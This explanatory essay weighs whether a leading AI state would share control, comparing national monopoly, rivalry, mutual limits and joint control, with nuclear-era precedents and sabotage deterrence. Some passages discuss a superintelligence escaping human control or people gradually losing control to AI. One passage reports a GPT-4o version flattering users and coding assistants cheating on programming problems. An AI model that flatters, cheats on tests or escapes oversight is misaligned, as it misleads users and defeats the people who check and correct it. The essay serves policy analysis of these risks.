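# One AI Power, Several, or Joint Control: Would a Leading State Give Up Its Hold on Advanced AI?

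## What unipolar, multipolar and jointly controlled AI would mean

Control over the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end up with one state, several rival states, or an international body set up by states. Much depends on the countries where the leading AI companies work, at present above all the United States, because any shared arrangement would require those countries to give something up. Governments faced a comparable choice over atomic energy between 1944 and 1946. People who argue about AI today borrow terms from that episode, from the academic study of great powers, and from philosophers who write about machine intelligence, and these terms are not always consistent with each other.

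### AGI, compute and model weights

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do most of the thinking work people do. The research institute RAND Europe (2025) defines it as systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, is considerably stricter, requiring AI to do essentially all such tasks, at any level of expertise, at lower cost than people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes superintelligence as far more capable than AGI, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 bill by US Congress members Sanders and Casar, applies the same word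 to any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, which most researchers would call AGI. A treaty limiting "superintelligence" would therefore take effect at very different times depending on which definition the negotiators used.

Training and running these systems takes compute, or processing power, most of which comes from specialized chips in data centers. Data centers are large and use a lot of electricity, so a government can find them and send police there. Training produces model weights, the file of numbers that makes up the finished model. Anyone who obtains the file and has enough compute can run a copy, and the original owner still has theirs.

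### Poles and singletons

In international relations, a pole is a state in the top rank of power. The usual definition goes back to the political scientist Kenneth Waltz. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth restate it in *International Relations Theory and the Consequences of Unipolarity*. They write that a pole has an especially large share of the resources states use to achieve their goals, and that it excels in every component of capability: population and territory, natural resources, economy, armed forces and the competence of its institutions. The measure is relative, so a state can drop out of the top rank without losing any resources. According to the paper, scholars largely agree that there were four or more poles before 1945, two by about 1950 and only one, the United States, by the 1990s. A world with one pole is unipolar, one with two is bipolar, and one with several is multipolar.

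People disagree about how strong a state must be to count as a pole. According to a critique from the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, great powers have never been equal on paper. Austria-Hungary counted as a pole because other leading states had to take it into account in peacetime and could expect a serious fight in war. This lower standard, which doesn't require equality, is more useful for AI because the practical question is who can force whom. A pole is therefore a state strong enough that no other can simply impose its will on it, though a company or coalition may occasionally qualify too.

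More states meet the lower bar. Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, counts eight nuclear-armed states besides the United States, from China to North Korea, that are strong enough to deter any attacker. A country could therefore lead the world in AI and still face several states it cannot coerce, unless its AI gave it a way around their weapons.

Even a world that is unipolar by Waltz's strict standard has no ruler. Monteiro stresses that its many states are still legally equal and have considerable freedom to pursue their own policies on matters they care about more than the strongest state does. If the strongest state could control how all the others behaved abroad, Monteiro would call it a hegemon and would no longer call the system unipolar.

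The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine and a democratic world republic would all be singletons. Bostrom adds that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain a huge variety of people and groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does.

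Polarity describes how strength is spread among states, while a singleton is defined by who has final authority. The United States of the 1990s was the only pole but not a singleton, because it could not tax France or redraw India's borders. A world republic would be a singleton shared by all states, possibly with no state much stronger than the others. An international body that ran all advanced AI would be a singleton only if control of AI gave it final authority over everything else.

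That could happen through a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others if it chose to. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that if AI improves itself quickly enough, the first project to build AGI might soon possess superintelligence, disarm its rivals without bloodshed and prevent anyone from catching up. The project would then be a world government in practice, whether one state or twenty owned it, and could choose whether to hand power back. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, argues, however, that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power, and might sometimes fail.

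### Three levels of concentration

Power over AI can be concentrated among states, among companies, or between human beings and AI systems, and it can be spread out at one level while concentrated at another. *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to sort the possibilities, describes four futures: American companies stay in charge, the US government takes over from them, Chinese organizations unexpectedly pull ahead, or a consortium of governments and firms from many countries develops AI together. A US government takeover would change who controls AI within the United States but might not change the balance of power between states, whereas a Chinese breakthrough would.

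For companies, the main variable is how many there are. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, compares a world with one leading AGI company to a world with several, and points out that competition makes it harder for each firm to hold back. A company that declines to build a harmful product gives up the profit, and another may build it anyway.

Every company also has a host, the state where the leading AI companies, data centers and model weights are located, which can therefore seize or regulate them. Bostrom lists tools that the US government already uses on defense contractors. It can block foreign investors, require security clearances, place its own staff inside a firm's facilities, and invoke the Defense Production Act to put government orders first. If these weren't enough, it could nationalize the company. Forethought argues that this makes a private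 company the least likely kind of project to end up ruling the world, because its government starts with far more force, can watch what the company is doing, and can step in. The argument seems right as long as the government notices in time, which it might not if a company's AI improved a great deal in a few months.

The level of humans and AI systems is the least familiar. Rendall and colleagues observe that a state with a decisive advantage could replace the anarchy among states with a hierarchy, and that a superintelligence that escaped human control might take the top place. It would then make little difference whether the project that built it had belonged to one country or to all of them.

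### Four arrangements

Among states, the possibilities reduce to four.

| Arrangement | Who holds the most advanced AI | What restrains the holders |
|---|---|---|
| National monopoly | One state alone | Its own laws and choices |
| Unrestrained competition | Several states | Each other's strength; no agreement |
| Mutual limits | Several states, each with its own projects | Agreed restrictions that inspectors check |
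| Joint control | An international body that owns or runs it, after states give up their own | The rules of that body |

"International control", the phrase that diplomats used about atomic energy in the 1940s, covers joint control and also the strong forms of mutual limits.

Real cases won't fit the table as neatly. If one country hosts three companies that compete fiercely, and no other country has anything close, then among states this is still a national monopoly, because the host can seize or regulate all three. Foreign customers may enjoy the low prices, but they have no protection if the host orders the companies to stop selling abroad, which Bostrom thinks a host might well do on security grounds.

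Without safeguards against the host government, selling shares to foreigners would not end a national monopoly on advanced AI. Bostrom imagines an "AGI Corp" in the United States whose shares anyone in the world could buy, including rival governments, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any one country. Shareholders would receive profits and vote, but the US government would still write the laws that the company obeyed and could halt work on more advanced models. Bostrom would like the US government to promise not to expropriate the company. He would also place some of its data centers abroad, where other governments could seize them as a last resort if the US broke that promise.

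A jointly owned project whose machines are largely on one member's soil is harder to classify. Forethought has designed one in some detail, modeled on Intelsat, an international organization that owned a global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes Intelsat as a better precedent for AGI than the usual scientific and military ones. The new body's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes and half of the data centers. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as which goals to train into the AI or whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of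 the founders, so the United States could block them but not pass them alone.

Voting rules do not stop a government from seizing data centers on its own territory. Forethought therefore proposes giving the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches for the data centers. It also proposes encrypting and dividing the model weights so that nobody can use them until two-thirds of the founders agree. The project counts as joint control only if these safeguards work. If American engineers could secretly bypass them, the United States would have a monopoly, with the other eight founders as junior partners.

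Two states that each run an AI project and admit inspectors have an arrangement of mutual limits, however intrusive the inspections are. The world stays bipolar because each state keeps its chips, staff and weights, and could expel the inspectors and resume the work it had agreed to limit. It would move toward joint control only if the inspecting body could run the systems or switch them off. Strict limits can still set a leading state back nearly as much as joint control would, because a state that agrees to stop training larger models loses the lead it expected to have next year, even though it keeps everything it has today.

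### What a state can give up

"Would the United States ever relinquish control of AI?" is a question with at least four meanings, in rising order of cost:

1. Sharing benefits. The leader gives others a cut of the profits or cheap access to its AI, and keeps every decision for itself. Forethought would extend both even to non-members, provided they stopped training frontier models of their own.
2. Admitting inspectors. The leader loses some secrecy and accepts limits that others can check. Its systems stay where they are.
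3. Giving others a vote. Other states can block or outvote the leader on at least some decisions. A vote that can never change an outcome is really just a courtesy, and belongs with the sharing of benefits.
4. Handing over the systems. An international body holds the weights and the compute, and the leader cannot take them back by giving an order.

Giving up control of AI is less straightforward than giving up an atomic bomb, because a state that hands over model weights can keep a copy. If it does, it has added a second holder without giving anything up. To give up control, it would have to delete its own copies and find a way to prove it had, or accept a scheme like Forethought's, in which no member has a usable copy. Compute is more like the bomb, since a state that hands over its chips no longer has them. This is one reason the location of data centers matters so much in these proposals.

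How far down that list would a leading state go, and what would make it go further? Pessimists answer that a state that leads in AI will not give up its lead, and they cite the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority. They conclude that joint control is unrealistic, leaving only a national monopoly or a contest between several powers. People who favor international arrangements concede part of this. Forethought considers global democratic control of AGI unlikely to be feasible because the United States would have to give up a lot of power, and Bostrom doubts that a UN-run project would appeal to those now in power.

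The argument has two weaknesses. A state that refuses to hand over its systems might still admit inspectors, so mutual limits could be possible even if joint control is not. And the failure of the 1946 plan supports the first premise only if the plan failed because the United States was unwilling to give up the bomb.

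## Whether a lead in AI can become lasting dominance

How much a leading state would lose by sharing control of advanced AI depends on how large an advantage its lead gives it. If the lead brings only somewhat better software and higher profits, the state could share a good deal and lose little. But if the lead would eventually allow it to disarm everyone else, sharing control would mean giving up world dominance, and its rivals would have good reason to stop it before it gained that ability.

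Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the idea of a decisive strategic advantage famous. Bostrom compared the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it with the time by which the front-runner leads the next project. If the transition takes less time than the lead, the front-runner completes it before any other project begins it.

### How a short lead could grow

The usual mechanism proposed for turning a lead into lasting dominance is an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research and the better AI that results speeds it up again. Rendall and colleagues think this has arguably begun, since AI coding agents already do much of the engineering. The state where this loop first runs fast pulls ahead of the others. It then has to turn better AI into a bigger economy and stronger armed forces.

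An example with two imaginary countries illustrates the first part of this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 AI models on a single scale of capability and estimates how quickly algorithms improve. Its central estimate is that each year developers need about a sixth of the computation they needed the year before to reach the same level. Suppose that country B is six months behind country A and that both have the same chips. Country A's algorithms would then be about 2.4 times (the square root of six) as efficient as country B's.

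Now suppose that A hands its research over to AI and moves ten times faster, while B carries on as before. In six months A makes five years of ordinary progress. When B reaches the point where A started, A's algorithms are 6⁵, or about 7,800, times better than B's. B can now automate its own research, and if it gets the same speedup it will stay exactly six months behind, but those six months now cover far more progress than before.

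The tenfold figure is a guess, but not an unusual one. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which most AI researchers said there was at least a 50% chance that technology in general would advance more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, capability rises with the logarithm of computation, so a 7,800-fold efficiency gain from five years of better algorithms adds about 1.5 points. For comparison, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one point apart. Ho and colleagues also matched the scale to the length of the tasks that models can complete, and by that measure a gain of 1.5 points makes the tasks roughly 250 times longer. If B's best AI could do a day's work on its own, A's could do about a working year's. This estimate extrapolates their fitted curve far beyond the data, but it gives a better idea of the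 gap than the 7,800-fold figure does.

The result also depends heavily on the yearly rate of improvement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of about threefold, while Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold, depending on which family of models they use for calibration.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Six-month lead at the ordinary pace | Six-month lead if only A moves ten times faster |
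|---|---|---|
| 1 (low end, Ho and colleagues) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 (older estimate) | 1.7 | 243 |
| 6 (central estimate, Ho and colleagues) | 2.4 | 7,776 |
| 50 (high end, Ho and colleagues) | 7.1 | about 310 million |

### What would break the calculation

Automated researchers still have to test their ideas on chips, which A has in limited supply. If the shortage holds A to three times the ordinary pace, its lead after six months is about 15-fold instead of 7,800-fold. Research may also get harder as the easy discoveries run out. If the tenfold pace lasts one month and then falls back to normal, the lead is about 9-fold. If algorithms can only improve so far, B reaches that limit six months after A and the gap closes.

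Theft could wipe out the lead in a day, since whoever steals the model weights also gets the automated researchers. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived for this reason. A reader replying to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a Forethought essay, argues instead that once AI does the research, no human will know the secrets, no human spy will be able to get inside, and the leader's AI will make its networks much harder to hack. This seems plausible for research ideas but less so for the weights, which are still a file on a machine.

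Building things may be the slowest part of turning a lead in AI into military power, as the political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. Even if an AI had a brilliant design for a drone swarm, people would still have to set up factories, settle thousands of small decisions between organizations with different goals, and train forces to use the drones. Fearon suspects that the biggest military gains will go to whichever country uses AI to make its defense industry radically more efficient, and that this depends more on its government than on its AI.

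### The economic route

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) argues that a country might dominate without threatening anyone, simply by outgrowing everyone else. Today large and small economies can grow at the same percentage rate, so their relative sizes stay the same. If AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn its output into more workers, and growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. Forethought models this as Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting size of the economy and k is a constant, so the growth rate is proportional to size. If one economy starts twice as large as another, and k is set so that the larger would grow without limit by year 20, the ratio between them is 3 to 1 after ten years and 11 to 1 after eighteen.

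Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow as one bloc. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The leader would first need more than half of world output. Forethought thinks this is possible because Britain's share of the world economy rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to around 70 percent.

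Forethought finds copying a harder problem. Followers don't have to make discoveries themselves, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on techniques that American companies had developed. AI also needs factories, raw materials and workers, most of which are outside the United States. If American AI instructed German workers in German plants to build new robots, the robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, Washington would have to stop American companies from making extremely profitable sales. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. It thinks this is most likely if the United States and its allies extended their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries together.

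*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), models the question more formally. It simulates two economies thousands of times under widely varying assumptions, tracking the gaps between them in technology, deployment and hardware. In some runs imitation erodes the lead, while in others even a modest lead compounds until the follower cannot compete. This can happen without an intelligence explosion, because wide use of AI generates data that improves it and profits that pay for more hardware. The model assumes that AI substitutes perfectly for human labor and never escapes control, so the results don't show how likely either outcome is. They do suggest that a follower has much more influence while the gap is small. An accompanying essay points out that Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors both eroded, so lasting dominance would break with precedent.

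### Fearon's case that nuclear weapons would survive

Wealth alone might not let the leading state give orders to a nuclear power. Fearon starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's observation that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet no one can safely invade it. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea but has not been able to make it stop building them. Fearon writes that great-power conflict before 1945 resembled wrestling, in which the stronger side wins, while conflict between nuclear states resembles an auction. Each side bids by accepting a risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome.

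A leading state could escape nuclear retaliation only by destroying a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them, or by shooting down nearly everything the rival fired.

A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, truck-mounted missiles, bombers and buried stockpiles at about the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the odds of success for a one-off event without real test data. The defender could cheaply lower those odds by adding decoys or by choosing its moves with private coin tosses, which no intelligence could predict without information about the tosses. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal and the United States could put them in Lake Superior. Hackers might disable a rival's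 command system, but only for a time, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The defender could also isolate its nuclear systems from outside networks more thoroughly than it does now.

Fearon thinks a perfect defense is even less likely. Maneuvering missiles and decoys would overwhelm the computers that track them. A desperate state could also smuggle in small nuclear devices, just as smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs across borders. Russia seems to have developed its nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo, which missile defenses can't intercept, partly because it worried about American interceptors.

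Fearon concedes that AI could improve the odds of a partly successful strike, and that the rush to restore deterrence would bring its own dangers. Fearon also concedes that an early lead could help a state seize marginal territory or attack Taiwan more effectively, and that reliable mind control would overturn the argument. But if Fearon is right about the rest, a leader that shared its AI would give up money and some conventional superiority, but not the power to rule China or Russia, which it never had.

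### The replies

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, interviewed by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, think the stakes of AI competition will depend largely on whether nuclear deterrence survives. Those who expect dominance have answered arguments like Fearon's in several ways.

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that disarming a nuclear power has always been physically possible but too expensive. For example, a defender cannot afford to keep up if stopping each $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, because so much of that cost is for intellectual work. At the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of spending, and office staff such as lawyers, accountants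 and salespeople take more than a fifth. If the leading state's interceptors fell to $100,000 each while its rival still paid $1 million per missile, the leading state could afford to intercept every missile. It could also afford radar satellites that spot the wakes of submarines, underwater drones that follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors waiting in orbit. The rival could build more silos, but each would cost more to build than the leading state would spend countering it.

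This is a serious reply to the claim that countermeasures will always keep up, but it deals less well with cheap countermeasures. A smuggled bomb avoids interceptors altogether, and a decoy could cost less than $1 million. Pimpale's argument also depends on the rival's costs staying high until the leader has launched its satellites and interceptors. In the example above, B gets A's cost-cutting AI six months after A does. Unless AI also shortens construction from years to months, B will be able to build countermeasures while A is still launching satellites.

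*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, accepts that nuclear states will respond but argues that they will be too slow. Their arsenals give them time to invest in sturdier deterrents, it says, but a state without comparable AI will eventually lose anyway. That may well be true of Pakistan or North Korea, though less clearly of China, which makes its own advanced AI.

Other replies appeal to how little anyone knows. Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The Modern War Institute at West Point, in *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, allows for a "wonder weapon" that overrides cyber defenses and disables enemy command systems. Fearon had anticipated this kind of argument, objecting that if one may imagine any capability that physics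 permits, there is no point in discussing defenses. Racing would make no sense either, because nobody could trust their own government with such powers. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be probable. That is fair, but it gives no reason to think the probability is high.

The last reply sets aside whether a disarming strike would work. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe. If China's leaders thought an American AI was about to neutralize their missiles, they might attack first, even if they were mistaken. Mueller adds that they might equally be content to let the Americans develop such an AI first and then copy it. Sabotage is a less drastic option than war, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a system of deterrence on it.

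Fearon's argument holds up reasonably well against all this when the lead is only months and the rival has a large arsenal and good AI. It is much weaker when the lead is several years or the rival has neither an arsenal of that size nor good AI.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based a policy on the hope of dominance. As Rendall and colleagues describe it, the United States should compete fiercely, use part of its lead to make AI safe, and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. They object that the plan requires China to do nothing while America builds superintelligence, and then either to accept American terms or to lose a war without inflicting more damage than America can bear. They add that an American monopoly could put a dictator in power in the United States.

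### The atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States alone held the world's most powerful weapon, the atomic bomb, from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. During those four years, the Soviet Union could not have hit an American city in return, so Fearon's obstacle did not exist. The United States still failed to prevent a Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or deter Stalin from blockading West Berlin that June.

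Part of the explanation is that the United States had few bombs ready to use. It had about nine in the middle of 1946, thirteen a year later and fifty in mid-1948, most of them in pieces that took a team days to assemble. Few bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied the plan to bomb seventy Soviet cities. They expected as many as 2.7 million deaths but did not expect the bombing alone to make the Soviet Union surrender or to keep its army from advancing into Western Europe. The United States also had fewer soldiers to stop such an advance, because it had sent most of them home.

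Some people wanted to use the American monopoly on atomic weapons while it lasted. Between 1945 and 1948, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should invite the Soviet Union into an international authority with sole control of these weapons, and threaten war if it refused. He thought Stalin would probably give way, and that if Stalin did not, a war while only one side had the bomb would be less terrible than a later one. The Baruch Plan, the American offer of 1946, did not threaten war, and the Soviet Union did not accept it. American officials did consider preventive war, but NSC 68, a policy paper of April 1950, rejected it because many Americans would find it repugnant and it might well not force a surrender.

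American officials also expected their nuclear monopoly to last longer. In the summer of 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Spies inside the American project had helped Soviet scientists copy its plutonium design, and the monopoly ended weeks after the CIA made that estimate.

The American atomic lead was weakened by scarce hardware, slow production and theft, three of the things that would invalidate the calculation for AI. It was also weakened by a reluctance to start a war, which the calculation leaves out. This is good evidence that a technical lead doesn't turn into dominance by itself, and that a leader may misjudge how long the lead will last. It is weaker evidence about a lead that reinforces itself. Atomic bombs didn't design better bombs, thirteen of them did nothing for American economic growth, and the United States in 1946 couldn't have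 added a million atomic physicists by the end of the year. AI might do the equivalent of all three, so an AI lead might widen every month.

In a 1951 essay, Russell predicted that unless something unforeseeable happened, by 2000 humanity would have destroyed itself, fallen back into barbarism or come under a single world government. None of the three happened. Politicians on both sides of the Cold War came to see nuclear war as unwinnable, and no one built a defense good enough to change their minds.

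### Pausing once one side has won

A 2026 argument for a long halt in AI development revives part of Russell's reasoning. It holds that great powers are unlikely to go on forever building ever better weapons against each other without one of them getting far enough ahead to disarm the rest. So sooner or later one country, coalition or AI will have military supremacy, through war or by agreement. Until then, each side can say that it dare not stop. Once the winner has no rival left to fear, it should stop well short of the most powerful AI it could build, and stay there for generations. One version would allow the next advance after a hundred years, unless 80 percent of the population voted against it. The argument's supporters present supremacy as the last sensible moment to stop, and would prefer a pause agreed much earlier.

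To keep the peace and catch anyone secretly building superintelligence, the winning state might need only a great many AIs of about expert human ability, which people would have to trust with a narrow task. If the state went on to build superintelligence, it would have to trust its AIs to design successors, which would design further successors, long after people had stopped understanding any of them. Supporters of this argument think that trust would be far harder to justify, and that a state with no competitors would have no reason to take that risk.

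A leading state may never achieve supremacy. The United States had no equal in 2000 and still could not have forced China to stop an AI program, because China had nuclear weapons and Russia might have reacted. If Fearon is right, the same will hold in 2030, and a government that waits for supremacy before pausing will keep racing in the meantime. Those who expect one state to dominate point to long-run consolidation, such as the 300 or so states of the Holy Roman Empire becoming about seven. But that took more than three centuries and still left several separate states.

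The people in charge after a victory would also be unlikely to show restraint, since they would owe their position to having built powerful AI against the advice of more cautious people. They might stop developing AI for the wrong reason, to keep their power, and leave everyone else in a stagnant world with no way to vote for change. If a peacekeeping force of AIs were used to make the settlement last, the AIs would have to be strong enough that no major power could switch them off. People might then no longer control the decision to pause or continue.

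Some critics argue that asking for a pause now is safer and easier to explain. A coalition that included every nuclear power could reach supremacy without a war, but its members would first have to agree on who commands the AIs that police them. States able to agree on that could probably agree to pause now.

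## Whether several AI powers could coexist

If no state ever reaches supremacy, several will continue to hold advanced AI, and they will compete without restraint unless they agree on limits. Relations between the United States and China already look much like this. Such competition could last for decades only if no competitor pulled far ahead, attacked the others or caused a disaster that hit them all.

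### What could keep rivals level

If Fearon is right that nuclear arsenals will survive advanced AI, a nuclear state that falls behind can still deter an invasion while it catches up.

Theft would help a trailing state catch up. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, thought China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025 and could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy lead who contributed to the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, also expected other states to stay close, because the leading companies were far from able to keep out government hackers. But Delaney noted in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that China's shortage of compute could leave it behind even if it had the same models.

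Trade gives each side something to lose from a conflict. Delaney suggests that even a dominant United States might leave China alone, partly because it would lose the gains from trade in a confrontation. This is a fairly weak restraint. Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other and still went to war in 1914, and a country whose AI could replace foreign workers and factories would need its trading partners less.

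The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in the same RAND collection, thinks uncertainty is more dangerous than AI itself. During a long approach to AGI, governments would have to guess at each other's abilities and might guess badly. She would rather move quickly and openly, with states tracking compute, auditing hardware and watching data centers' energy use, so that everyone has similar information. She concedes that a state that opened up while its rival hid could end up worse off. The openness would therefore have to be mutual, which would require some sort of agreement first.

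### Cutting safety to keep up

A developer that skips testing an AI system can release it sooner. Brundage thinks companies already do this. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Outside testers were getting days or weeks with new models, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage accepts that better procedures explain some of the speedup, but companies with better procedures should also have been catching more faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and widely sold coding assistants cheated on programming problems.

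An invented example shows how two states that would both prefer caution can end up rushing. Suppose leading in AI is worth 100 to each, coming second is worth nothing, and a disaster costs each of them 100. If both are careful or both rush, they have equal chances of leading. If only one rushes, it leads four times out of five. Each rushed project carries a 10 percent chance of a disaster that hits both states. On average they can expect:

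| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A 50, B 50 | A 8, B 62 |
| A rushes | A 62, B 8 | A 21.5, B 21.5 |

Each state does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and end up with 21.5 instead of 50. But if the loss from a disaster is greater than 250, each does better by being careful, again whatever the other does. A government that took the danger seriously enough would therefore slow down for its own sake, without a treaty. Fear of the rival makes this less likely, because if coming second means subjugation, and not just a smaller share of the profits, the disaster has to look much worse before caution is the better choice.

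Rushing may also be a poor way to win. RAND argued in 2026 that a firm or nation that lost the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it was even modestly better at managing risk and recovering from accidents. That is a good reason for caution about recoverable accidents, but caution would not protect a state whose rival released something that nobody could stop.

### War, leaks and handing over decisions

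A war could start without anyone planning it. Brundage compares the danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when the stock market plunged within minutes. Military AI systems reacting to each other at machine speed could turn a small clash into a large one before any leader understood what was happening. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each go to war expecting to win. Weaker states that were losing ground might also let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this.

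A government might also start a war deliberately, to stop a rival's AI project before it was finished. The superpowers had years to adapt to nuclear weapons, and they developed doctrines and regular contacts between their armed forces. Brundage points out that the competitive position in AI can change within weeks or months, so a frightened government might believe it had almost no time left.

Having more holders also gives dangerous AI more places to leak from. Fearon is more worried about individuals and small groups using AI to make biological or chemical weapons than about war between great powers. They would only need a model that was good enough, not the best one. Suppose that each holder has a 2 percent chance a year of leaking such a model. Over twenty years, a single holder would have a 33 percent chance of at least one leak, and five holders would have an 87 percent chance between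 them. Nobody knows the real rates, and a monopolist that sold its AI carelessly could pose a greater risk than five careful states.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, describes a slower danger, in which people gradually lose control without a war or an accident. A company or army that lets AI make its decisions can act faster than one that waits for a person to approve them. The cautious ones fall behind and eventually copy the others. People come to depend on systems they don't understand and can't easily take the decisions back. Several AI powers might then coexist for a very long time without people really being in charge of any of them. This pressure would be weaker if only one state held advanced AI, although companies and agencies inside that state would still compete.

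### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think great powers can restrain each other by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which any attacker would be destroyed in return. A state with a vastly more powerful AI could dominate its rivals, or lose control of the AI and destroy them. Either prospect threatens the rivals' survival, so they will try to disable the project before it is finished. If every government expects this, none will bid for dominance.

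Under MAIM, a state would begin with spying and covert sabotage, perhaps by degrading a training run. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks, to physical attacks on data centers, and finally to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest attacks gives the other side a chance to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to discuss which projects they would attack, build data centers far from cities, and develop ways to inspect them. Their Multipolar Strategy combines MAIM with keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and staying economically competitive.

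*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes something like this as a possible default, and lists earlier sabotage of nuclear programs in Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea. These cases show that states are willing to carry out such sabotage. The results are less encouraging, since North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, and the cases provide little evidence of how a major nuclear power would react.

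Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and find that MAIM lacks or might lack most of them. In nuclear deterrence, for example, a state can tell who has fired missiles at it and can count on enough of its own surviving to fire back. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM is a form of preemption, closer to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program than to MAD. Sabotage can wreck a project even if no one knows who did it, and the saboteur doesn't have to absorb a first strike. That answers two of the seven points, but MAIM still requires that rivals can see a dangerous project and know roughly what will provoke an attack, that sabotage works, and that the fighting stays limited.

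### Could a rival see it coming, and know the line?

Large data centers are hard to hide, but their size doesn't reveal how good the AI inside them is. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which owed much of its success to better algorithms. Its release surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations, even though American intelligence agencies had been following Chinese AI for years. Arnold expects both false alarms and missed advances. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence, or they might miss a new design that needed few chips.

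Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would improve it. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that this is circular: states are supposed to secure inspections by threatening sabotage, but they can't credibly threaten to punish a violation that they need the inspections to detect.

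The weak security that lets Chinese spies read an American company's files probably also lets them copy its models, which gives China less reason to attack. If security improved enough to stop the copying, China would have more reason to attack but less information about the target.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose that the trigger for an attack should be a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI with no human involvement. Abecassis objects that this is about the last point at which a rival could react. Companies can also approach this trigger in small steps, automating a little more of their research each month, and no single step would justify a missile strike.

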